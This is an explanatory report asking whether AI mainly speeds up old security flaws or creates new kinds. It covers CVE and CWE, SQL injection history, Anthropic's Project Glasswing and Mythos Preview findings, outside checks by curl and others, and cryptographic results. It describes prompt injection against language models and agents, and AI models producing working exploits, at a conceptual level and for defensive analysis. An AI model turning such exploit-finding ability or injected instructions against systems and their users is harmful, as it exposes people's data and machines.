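# Does AI mainly speed up old security flaws or create new kinds?

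## What makes a vulnerability old or new

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a particular system that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do, such as read another customer's records or take over a machine across the internet. People have hunted for such flaws for decades, some to repair them and some to exploit them. AI systems now search ordinary software for flaws, and write code to exploit them, faster than people did. They are also software, and they bring their own weaknesses to the mailboxes, browsers and files that companies connect them to. Whether AI mainly speeds up an old problem or creates a new one depends a good deal on what "new" means, and people in computer security use the word in several ways.

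### The basic terms

Suppose the maker of a home security camera wants repair staff to be able to log in, so a programmer writes an administrator password into the camera's software. Every camera of that model then accepts the same password, and no owner can change it.

The vulnerability is the fixed password in this camera model's software. The weakness class is the general mistake of putting a fixed password inside a program, which other programmers make in different products. An exploit is a working means of using the vulnerability, in this case little more than a script that finds the login page and enters the password. The attack surface is all the places where an outsider's input can reach the camera, including the login page, the phone app and the update channel. If the maker closed the login page to the internet, the attack surface would shrink, but the password would still be in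 the program.

Some names for a flaw depend on timing. If someone attacks the camera before its maker has published a corrected program, or patch, the flaw is a zero-day. After the patch is published, the same flaw is called an n-day, and it can still be exploited on every camera whose owner has not updated. Once there is evidence that attackers have used the flaw, it is a known exploited vulnerability. Several organizations keep lists of these vulnerabilities, and the lists differ.

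### Two catalogues

The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw "resulting from a weakness" that an attacker can exploit to harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each record has a number, a brief description and references, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, including companies that number the flaws in their own products. The list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to XM Cyber's *What is a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposure (CVE)?*. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report for The Record, cites a US government count of more than 67,000 new entries between January and September 2026.

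The American non-profit MITRE maintains a separate catalogue of weakness classes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *New to CWE* uses the fixed password, CWE-798, as its worked example. An entry describes the mistake, the stage of a product's life at which it tends to be introduced, its usual consequences and the ways to prevent it, and cites real CVE records as examples. The camera would therefore get a new CVE number and a CWE number that has existed for years. Most talk of "new vulnerabilities" refers to new cases of known weaknesses like this one.

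CVE and CWE are not enough to answer the question about AI. CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI, and cloud providers often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number, according to Google research reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Any count of AI-found flaws is therefore too low by an unknown amount. CWE grows, with updates three or four times a year according to MITRE's *About CWE*, but a new entry can describe a mistake closely related to an old one.

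### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), NCSC technical director David C writes that there is only ever the "next token". An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues predicting from there. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), describes agentic systems as combining planning, tool use, memory and autonomy, with limited human supervision. This loop interests attackers because its input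 can include a stranger's email and its output can become an action on someone's account.

### Four questions

"New" can mean at least four things, and each gives a question to put to any case:

1. Is the underlying mistake new?
2. Is the way in new?
3. Do the known fixes work?
4. Has AI changed only the number and speed?

Whether the mistake is new depends on how specifically it is described. A broad description, such as a program trusting input it shouldn't, covers so many attacks that almost nothing looks new, while a detailed enough description makes every bug unique. CWE sorts its entries into levels of specificity, and its "Base" level holds classes specific enough to have particular methods of detection and prevention. That seems the right level for a defender, who wants to know whether an existing remedy applies.

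Prompt injection, meaning text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, shows how much the level of classification matters. In November 2024, MITRE gave it a Base-level class of its own, *CWE-1427*, under the older and broader class of command injection. Prompt injection can therefore be called new because it has its own class, or old because that class falls under an older one. The entry is not used much. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in another public vulnerability database, showed 19 vulnerabilities under it in the summer of 2026. According to MITRE's guidance, some cases, including indirect ones where the text arrives in third-party content, may belong in a different class, which may be part of the reason.

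Singh and colleagues looked for CWE counterparts to the ten leading risks of language-model applications, as listed by the security non-profit OWASP. They found at least one for nine of the ten. The exception was misinformation, which they trace to the way models generate text and not to a flaw in the software's code. A counterpart in the catalogue shows that a risk resembles a known weakness, but it does not establish that the old repair will work.

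An attacker's way in depends on the system's attack surface. Suppose the camera's fixed password worked only over a cable, and the maker then added remote access. The programmer's mistake would be the same, but a burglar who once had to be in the house could now be in another country. Companies make the same sort of change when they connect an agent to a mailbox.

Anyone with a security budget probably cares most about whether known fixes work. If they do, the system's owner has to apply them everywhere and sooner; otherwise, the owner has to limit what the system can do when it goes wrong, or not use it for that task.

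If AI found the same mixture of flaws that people find, but more of them each month, only number and speed would have changed, and the answers to the other three questions would stay the same. If it found a different mixture, something besides speed would have changed, even if every class in the mixture were decades old. Speed alone can still do serious damage, because even a good patch doesn't protect a system that attackers reach before its owner installs it.

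### The questions applied to SQL injection

Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. A news site might take an article's number from the web address and put it into a SQL command. In a SQL injection attack, someone replaces the number with text that makes the database do something else, such as return private data, as Troy Hunt, founder of a site that tracks data breaches, explains in Motherboard's *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away* (2015). The hacker magazine Phrack published what may be the first description of the attack, by Jeff Forristal, in December 1998, nine months before the CVE list opened.

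The general mistake behind SQL injection was old. David C counts SQL injection, cross-site scripting (slipping a script into a web page that other people view) and the exploitation of buffer overflows as cases of one problem, in which a system handles data as if it were instructions. Buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some input, were already well known when SQL injection appeared; the Morris worm had spread through one in 1988. But SQL injection needed new fixes, because nothing that stops a buffer overflow will protect a database query. It now has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, CWE-89.

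The route of attack was also new, or nearly so. Forristal recalled in an interview for *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (Kerner, 2013) that few websites ran full SQL Server databases in the late 1990s, and many used simple Microsoft Access ones. Site owners were making databases reachable by anyone with a browser, but Forristal said there were "no real security properties fronting a database".

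According to Forristal, Microsoft answered that the finding was "not a problem". But a complete fix did exist, called a prepared statement or parameterised query. The programmer sets the form of the command in advance and leaves a slot for the visitor's input. The database engine treats whatever the visitor types there as data and can never read it as an instruction. In *SQL Injection*, a history of the attack, Horner and Hyslip call the countermeasures relatively simple compared with those for viruses and other malware.

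Developers often failed to use the fix for SQL injection even after it was available. David C puts the peak of the attacks around 2010, by which time SQL had become a core part of many websites. In 2015, attackers still used SQL injection in the breach of the British telecoms company TalkTalk, which exposed the personal details of at least 150,000 people. The people Motherboard interviewed blamed a shortage of trained programmers, managers who wanted working software before secure software, and online tutorials that taught the vulnerable way of writing queries. Better defaults made the flaw rare in websites only after years of breaches.

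On the question of number and speed, earlier automation can stand in for AI. Automation played hardly any part in SQL injection in 1998. In eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009), Tom Cross, a research manager at IBM, said that criminals had worked out how to use SQL injection broadly only in the previous year or year and a half. By the time of the Motherboard article, attackers had tools that crawled a site and tested its forms, and scripts that collected likely targets from a search engine. The Pwnie Awards, given annually by security researchers, noted an upsurge in automated attacks in one year and a reported total of more than half a million compromised websites.

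SQL injection was a new class within an old family of flaws. It came through a new opening and had a complete fix that people were slow to use. Mass attacks exploited the same mistake about a decade after Forristal described it, when many more websites relied on SQL and attackers had automated the work. This is a reason not to be reassured by the claim that AI only makes attacks faster.

### Who holds which position

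CyberSaint, a vendor of risk-management software, argues in *Does AI Create New Cybersecurity Risks?* that AI "does not create new attack vectors" but accelerates familiar ones, so organisations need their existing controls to run faster. This claim covers only attackers who use AI against systems a company already runs. CyberSaint treats the company's own use of AI as a separate matter of governance, so the claim excludes much of what might be new. Google Cloud comes close to the same view without that restriction, writing that the root causes of the most pressing problems are "rarely novel AI-specific attacks" and more often basic implementation flaws and neglected upkeep.

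Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the types of vulnerabilities people discover as well as the pace. Verma (2026), writing for the security vendor Securin in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, also argues that AI does more than find what humans would find "but faster", because AI-found flaws cluster in memory corruption, where a program reads or writes memory it should not. Memory corruption is one of the oldest classes of weakness, so this is evidence of a change in the mix of known flaws rather than of new kinds.

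David C argues in an NCSC article that some AI flaws differ in kind from older ones. In this view, prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does, because a language model doesn't inherently distinguish between instructions and data.

These positions contradict each other less than their headlines do, and they could all be right because they address different questions. CyberSaint mostly discusses mistakes and how attackers get in, Google's analysts and Securin discuss whether only speed has changed, and the NCSC discusses fixes. Researchers who count flaws in AI products divide in a similar way. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found no weakness specific to language models, while *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found a markedly different mix of classes among flaws that run through the model itself.

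### New weaknesses in ordinary systems

AI might discover kinds of weakness that nobody knew about in systems that have nothing to do with AI. The choice between "AI speeds up old flaws" and "AI systems have new flaws" leaves out this possibility.

The closest example so far comes from cryptography. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November 2026 that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys for an older key size of RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. Keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure. Weeks later, Anthropic released four papers with results from an internal version of its Claude model. One gives new methods by which a future quantum computer could attack two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking'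 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports no immediate danger, and the other three papers support the security of that family of encryption methods.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in long-standing mathematics while testing unreleased models, according to the newsletter article *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The companies have named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. US agencies said the findings affect "some cryptography currently in use" but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to their statement as quoted in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026).

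Judged by the four questions, the RSA result is partly new and partly old. The mathematics is new, and no programming error is involved. But for a company that still uses 1024-bit keys, the problem falls under an existing CWE class, inadequate encryption strength, and the known fix, a longer key, works.

The case for new classes of vulnerability is weaker in ordinary program code. The vendor Radware's *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades* describes AI models that combine decade-old techniques human researchers had failed to connect, and says AI can be dangerous without inventing new categories of flaw. But it is too early to rule out new classes. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and its entry in the CWE catalogue dates from late 2024. At that pace, a class of mistake that an AI system uncovered this autumn might not appear in the catalogue until the end of 2028.

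## Project Glasswing and the search for flaws in widely used software

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said it would not release to the public. It withheld the model because it did not yet have safeguards to contain the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could search their own software first. Anthropic has also published running totals from its own searches of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, so outsiders can compare the first claims with the patches that followed.

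Automated searches for flaws long predate Project Glasswing. Since 2016 Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fed open-source programs large amounts of generated input and watched for crashes, a technique called fuzzing. By August 2023 it had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, a report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent, which uses a language model, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release.

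### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

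An old flaw isn't necessarily dangerous. In the technical report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone could easily turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working exploit. They also report that the OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs of the model, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

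Anthropic also worried that Mythos Preview could exploit the flaws it found. The company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at developing exploits as a primary reason for its restricted release.

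According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find security flaws. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other companies could expect their models to develop it too. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

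Access has since widened, with interruptions. In May, Anthropic let partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, as Quartz (2026) reported. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That month it also gave a small group of vetted partners access to a successor model, Mythos 5. It then had to withdraw the model under US export controls and later restored it for a set of US organisations, according to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, and the original Glasswing members are moving into that scheme.

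### From 23,019 findings to one attack

By 22 May Anthropic had run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives a total of 23,019 vulnerabilities, of which the model itself rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. The partners had separately found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, but the public can check very little of that work.

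Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on known flaws, looked at what had become of the 23,019. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 1,611 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 126 published CVEs and one flaw that attackers had used. Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed much higher totals for 2 November.

| | July 2026 (Garrity) | 2 November 2026 (Anthropic) |
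|---|---|---|
| Findings by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 7,349 |
| CVE records | 126 published | 230 issued |
| Flaws with confirmed attacks | 1 | no figure |

The fall from 23,019 to 1,611 mostly reflects a queue of findings waiting for human review. The larger number counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported to a program's maintainers or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding's details that readers can later use to check that nobody has changed them. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings and write reports, and says this human review limits the pace.

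False alarms account for much less of the fall. By late May reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical, and judged 1,587 of them, about 91%, to be real. If that rate held for all 23,019 findings, false alarms would remove only about 2,200. But reviewers counted a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code.

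Duplicates are another problem, which Anthropic seems to have underestimated. Its total of findings reported to maintainers fell from October to November because many turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawn entries in the ledger and only 202 fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt the rate of real findings. That inference is shaky because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details and the finding gets a new hash.

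Garrity's 1,611 and 126 come from different lists. The first is the length of Anthropic's ledger, while the second comes from Garrity's own tracking of CVEs credited to Anthropic, some of which the ledger did not show. In June VulnCheck pointed out that the ledger even lacked the one CVE that Anthropic had named at the launch. (That flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, is on the November dashboard.)

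Slow disclosure still explains most of the gap between those two numbers. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Others fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number. Anthropic was also slow. By July, more than 150 findings had passed its own publication deadline, and it did not update the ledger between May and late August. Garrity found in September that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

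Severity also matters, because maintainers have less reason to hurry over a minor flaw. Among the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. Anthropic attributes the gap between Claude and the maintainers to severity rules that each project sets for itself and that Claude has no access to. The maintainers' ratings are probably the better guide to danger, because maintainers know how people run their software.

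The fall from 126 CVEs to one attack is the least useful figure for judging the quality of the findings, because attackers use only a small share of all published flaws, whoever finds them, and evidence of an attack often surfaces long after publication. The one attack used CVE-2026-26980, a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck saw attackers try it on vulnerable machines that the company runs as bait.

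By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. It had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Part of the growth in reports since the summer therefore comes from leaving the checking to maintainers, who also have to write the patches.

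The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and he complained that Anthropic withheld the details. The complaint about details is weaker now that those of dozens of flaws are public, but most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no patch.

### Checks by people outside Anthropic

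The best-known independent check comes from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but after waiting for weeks he instead received a report from someone else who had run the model on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl team spent several hours reviewing them and agreed with one, which was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the team classed the last as an ordinary bug.

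Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". But he wrote in the same post that AI tools find security flaws far better than older code analysers do. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* (2026) reports a more favourable interpretation, common in the industry, that curl is so secure that the model had little to find.

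Later events count against that reading. At the end of May, in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg reported that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. By November, the total for 2026 had reached 81 vulnerabilities. Some of these may be in code written after the Mythos scan, but it's unlikely that most are. The scan evidently missed a lot that other people, many of them also using AI, later found.

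In November the curl project tried Anthropic's newer OSS Scanner service, which sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

These results help explain how Anthropic can report that 94% of reviewed findings are valid while maintainers complain. In the curl batch, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% described what the project calls a vulnerability. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for that label. Anyone who takes "valid finding" to mean "security hole" will greatly overestimate the danger, at least for software as well maintained as curl.

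Firefox is the strongest case in Anthropic's favour. According to Anthropic's May report, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's developers accepted the findings as worth fixing. But the comparison does not show how much of the increase came from the better model, because Mozilla may also have searched longer or covered more of the code.

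AI was also used to find flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL before Mythos Preview existed. In January 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all of which the security startup AISLE had found with its own AI system. OpenSSL protects a large share of the world's internet traffic, and people had audited it closely for years. Anthropic's dashboard now lists another OpenSSL flaw, found with Claude and rated critical, so AISLE's search had not found every flaw either.

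To separate the model's skill from the publicity around it, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up over earlier models, in a field that was already improving fast.

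Epoch AI was less sure about the model's skill at finding flaws. It counted new high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations, which exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, but also with a surge in spending on this kind of search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI suspects that the practical gain is fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Later evidence on severity is mixed, given how often maintainers have disagreed with Claude's ratings.

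Unit 42, using models from several companies, searched more projects than Anthropic had by May. In two months its automated system examined 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 85 matched public reports, most of which appeared two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found the flaw. Other people were evidently searching the same code at about the same time. Unit 42 assumes that attackers are among them, which is plausible, though the overlap doesn't prove it.

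The figure of 14,090 should be read with caution. Unit 42 calls a flaw confirmed when its system can trigger it in a clean test environment, whether or not the maintainers agree that it matters. The report also describes 4,141 cases in which one program is exposed through a flaw in another that it depends on, and traces them to about 1,300 underlying flaws. If those cases are part of the total, the number of separate mistakes is considerably smaller. The share of flaws rated high or critical is 40% under the newest version of the standard scoring system and 29% under the previous one. Palo Alto Networks also sells the kind of protection that the report recommends for software that has no patch yet.

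Unit 42's comparison of models on 14 projects may be more useful than the headline figure. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 that no other model found. Even the least productive found 93 that the others missed. This fits what happened at curl and OpenSSL, where each new search found flaws that earlier ones had missed. A clean result from one AI tool is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, and there are probably many more undiscovered flaws than any single count suggests.

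### Known mistakes in unexpected places

Stenberg, who has reviewed more AI-written security reports than almost anyone, said that AI tools find "the usual and established kind of errors" and that curl had received no reports of a new kind. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but also saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

The flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are also mostly of familiar kinds. Of the 95 CVE records it listed publicly in early November, about two thirds are memory corruption, mostly writing past the end of a buffer. Most of the rest are failures to check a login, a certificate or a permission, and various kinds of injection. Only one record is labeled "other", and it is a buffer overflow in LibreOffice. The Ghost flaw, the only one that Garrity found attackers using, is a SQL injection, a type of flaw for which a complete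 fix has long existed.

The OpenBSD flaw shows that the models can recognize when familiar mistakes combine to create a flaw. According to Carlini and colleagues, it combines a missing check on a number with an overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it and changes sign. Programmers have known about both kinds of mistake for decades. The missing check was harmless by itself, and the code that crashed the machine looked unreachable. The hard part was noticing that the two mistakes together made an apparently impossible condition possible. Nobody reported the flaw for 27 years.

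The kinds of flaws found depend heavily on where people search. Memory errors make up only 4% of Unit 42's findings, compared with two thirds of Anthropic's published ones. Most of Unit 42's projects are written in JavaScript or Go, which largely manage memory for the programmer. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors in older languages, partly because a tool can verify them reliably. Curl is written in one of those older languages, yet a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the year's 81 curl vulnerabilities.

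The absence of new classes is not settled, for two reasons. First, the design of a search affects what it can find. Unit 42's system breaks an audit into specific checks, such as whether a visitor's input can reach a database query, so it will mostly report mistakes that its designers already had in mind. Second, Anthropic's results are better evidence because its model had much more freedom, but the 95 public records are only about 2% of the number of flaws it has reported. An unfamiliar kind of mistake might also take longer to fix, and so stay private for longer.

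For now, the flaws these searches find are of old kinds, and known fixes work on them. AI has changed how many flaws people find and how much expertise and money it takes to find them. It has done much less to speed up patching, at least in open-source projects, where volunteers still write many of the patches.

### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption

Google DeepMind's two results on 1024-bit RSA, which Kovacs reported, are a harder test because no programmer made a mistake. RSA's security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number into its two primes. Computers use RSA signatures to check that a software update really comes from its maker. Easier forgery is dangerous because a forger could pass off a malicious update as genuine on any device that still trusts 1024-bit keys.

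Few people are likely to be relying on keys of that size. The US standards agency NIST stopped approving them for new signatures after 2013 because cryptographers expected attacks to become affordable. The most exposed people are probably those with old equipment that nobody has updated, and they already had a good reason to replace it.

A result from July 2026 fits less well with the view that AI only finds familiar problems. Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, had found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK had reached the third round of a NIST competition for new standards. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, at a computing cost of around $100,000. It found a symmetry in the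 underlying mathematics that experts had missed in two years of review. Recovering a secret key from the smallest test version would now take about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, roughly 67 million times fewer.

HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the competition. A catalogue of coding errors would not have helped them, and they had no patch that would leave the scheme unchanged. Still, human mathematicians have made similar discoveries. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, another candidate for protection against quantum computers. NIST holds long public competitions to find such failures before anyone depends on the schemes.

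The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December could change this assessment. A few days earlier, Germany's federal information-security office had said it was examining a claim that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Nobody has published evidence of such a break. If one exists, a somewhat longer key might no longer be enough, and a great many organisations would have to replace the encryption method itself.

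## What AI-found flaws look like and how often they are attacked

Anthropic's ledger covers only one company's searches, too little to show how AI is affecting software flaws in general. In 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, VulnCheck and Securin each looked more broadly, comparing the AI-found flaws on the CVE list with the rest. Google and Securin found that AI turns up an unusual mix of flaws. The results on attacks seem to conflict. VulnCheck found that attackers use AI-found flaws about as often as other flaws, while Securin found that they use them four times as often.

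### More than 100,000 CVEs in eleven months

The CVE list grew very fast during the year. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built from the CVE Program's own records, has these monthly totals:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 |

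The first eleven months of 2026 had 106,057 CVEs, two and a half times as many as the same months of 2025. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig. Epoch AI counted 4,275 and 12,252 for those months. The counts probably differ because the two organisations date or filter the records differently.

A CVE total depends on how much cataloguing people do as well as on how many flaws they find. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that publications from January to April ran 46% ahead of a forecast made in February. Two organisations accounted for almost all the excess. GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had previously listed only in its own database, and it published 4,313 records, up from 785 a year earlier. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation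 has claimed, published 837, up from 26. Gamblin concluded that software had not suddenly become less secure.

That explanation fits the spring better than the rest of the year. Gamblin's revised forecast, which assumed that cataloguing would continue at its new pace, predicted 5,593 CVEs for November, but the actual number was three times that. Software makers were also reporting far more flaws in their own products. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed 206 vulnerabilities in June, a record at the time, and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Anthropic had started Project Glasswing in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI had announced similar programmes in May. The timing suggests that AI accounts for a good part of the later growth, though how large a part is a guess.

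The new CVEs also have higher severity ratings. In Epoch AI's data, the share rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 50% in the first eleven months of 2026. Most of those ratings come from the organisation that publishes the record. Google's analysts make their own ratings, and they call a flaw high-risk only if an attacker could use it reliably, with a direct effect and no major obstacle. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that they rated 350 of August's disclosures high-risk, up from 131 in January but still only 3% of the total.

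### How the three comparisons work

| | Google | VulnCheck | Securin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September | 28 July | 29 July |
| Months of 2026 covered | January to August | January to June | January to July |
| AI-found flaws | those that analysts judged likely | 1,061 | 185 |
| Compared with | other CVEs | all CVEs of the half-year | 40,323 CVEs of 2026 |
| What it compares | consequences, risk ratings | attacks | weakness classes, exploits, attacks |

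In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) merged two lists of AI-assisted discoveries, a personal record of CVEs credited to Anthropic and a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Garrity then looked up all 1,061 flaws in VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. At Securin, Verma compared CVEs that had a public AI credit with all CVEs from 2026 and with the 1,654 of those that had a public exploit. (The article gives the number of AI-found flaws as 186 in one place and 185 elsewhere.) VulnCheck and Securin both sell services that help companies decide what to patch first, so neither is disinterested.

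Flaws described as "AI-found" can take very different amounts of human work to find. An autonomous agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Naveen Sunkavally found a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, with help from Claude. According to VulnCheck, Sunkavally always has Claude take a first pass at source code before hunting for flaws in it. Attackers later used both flaws, and VulnCheck lists both products among those attacked through AI-found flaws.

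### An unusual mix of familiar classes

According to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, Google found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other CVEs. Remote code execution lets an attacker run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Google's analysts rated 58% of the likely AI-found flaws as medium-risk and 39% as low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others, which leaves about 3% of each group with a higher rating. AI-found flaws are therefore less often low-risk, but they don't seem to reach Google's top ratings more often than other flaws do.

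Securin sorted the flaws by weakness class instead:

| Share of recorded weakness classes | AI-found CVEs | All 2026 CVEs | 2026 CVEs with a public exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 50.1% | 18.4% | 9.8% |
| Injection | 4.2% | 23.0% | 31.0% |

The table uses the percentages from the opening summary of Verma's article. The body of the article gives different percentages and doesn't explain the discrepancy. In the body, memory corruption makes up 57.7% of the AI-found group and 19.0% of all CVEs, while injection makes up 3.8% and 20.1%. The contrast between the AI-found group and all CVEs is large in both versions.

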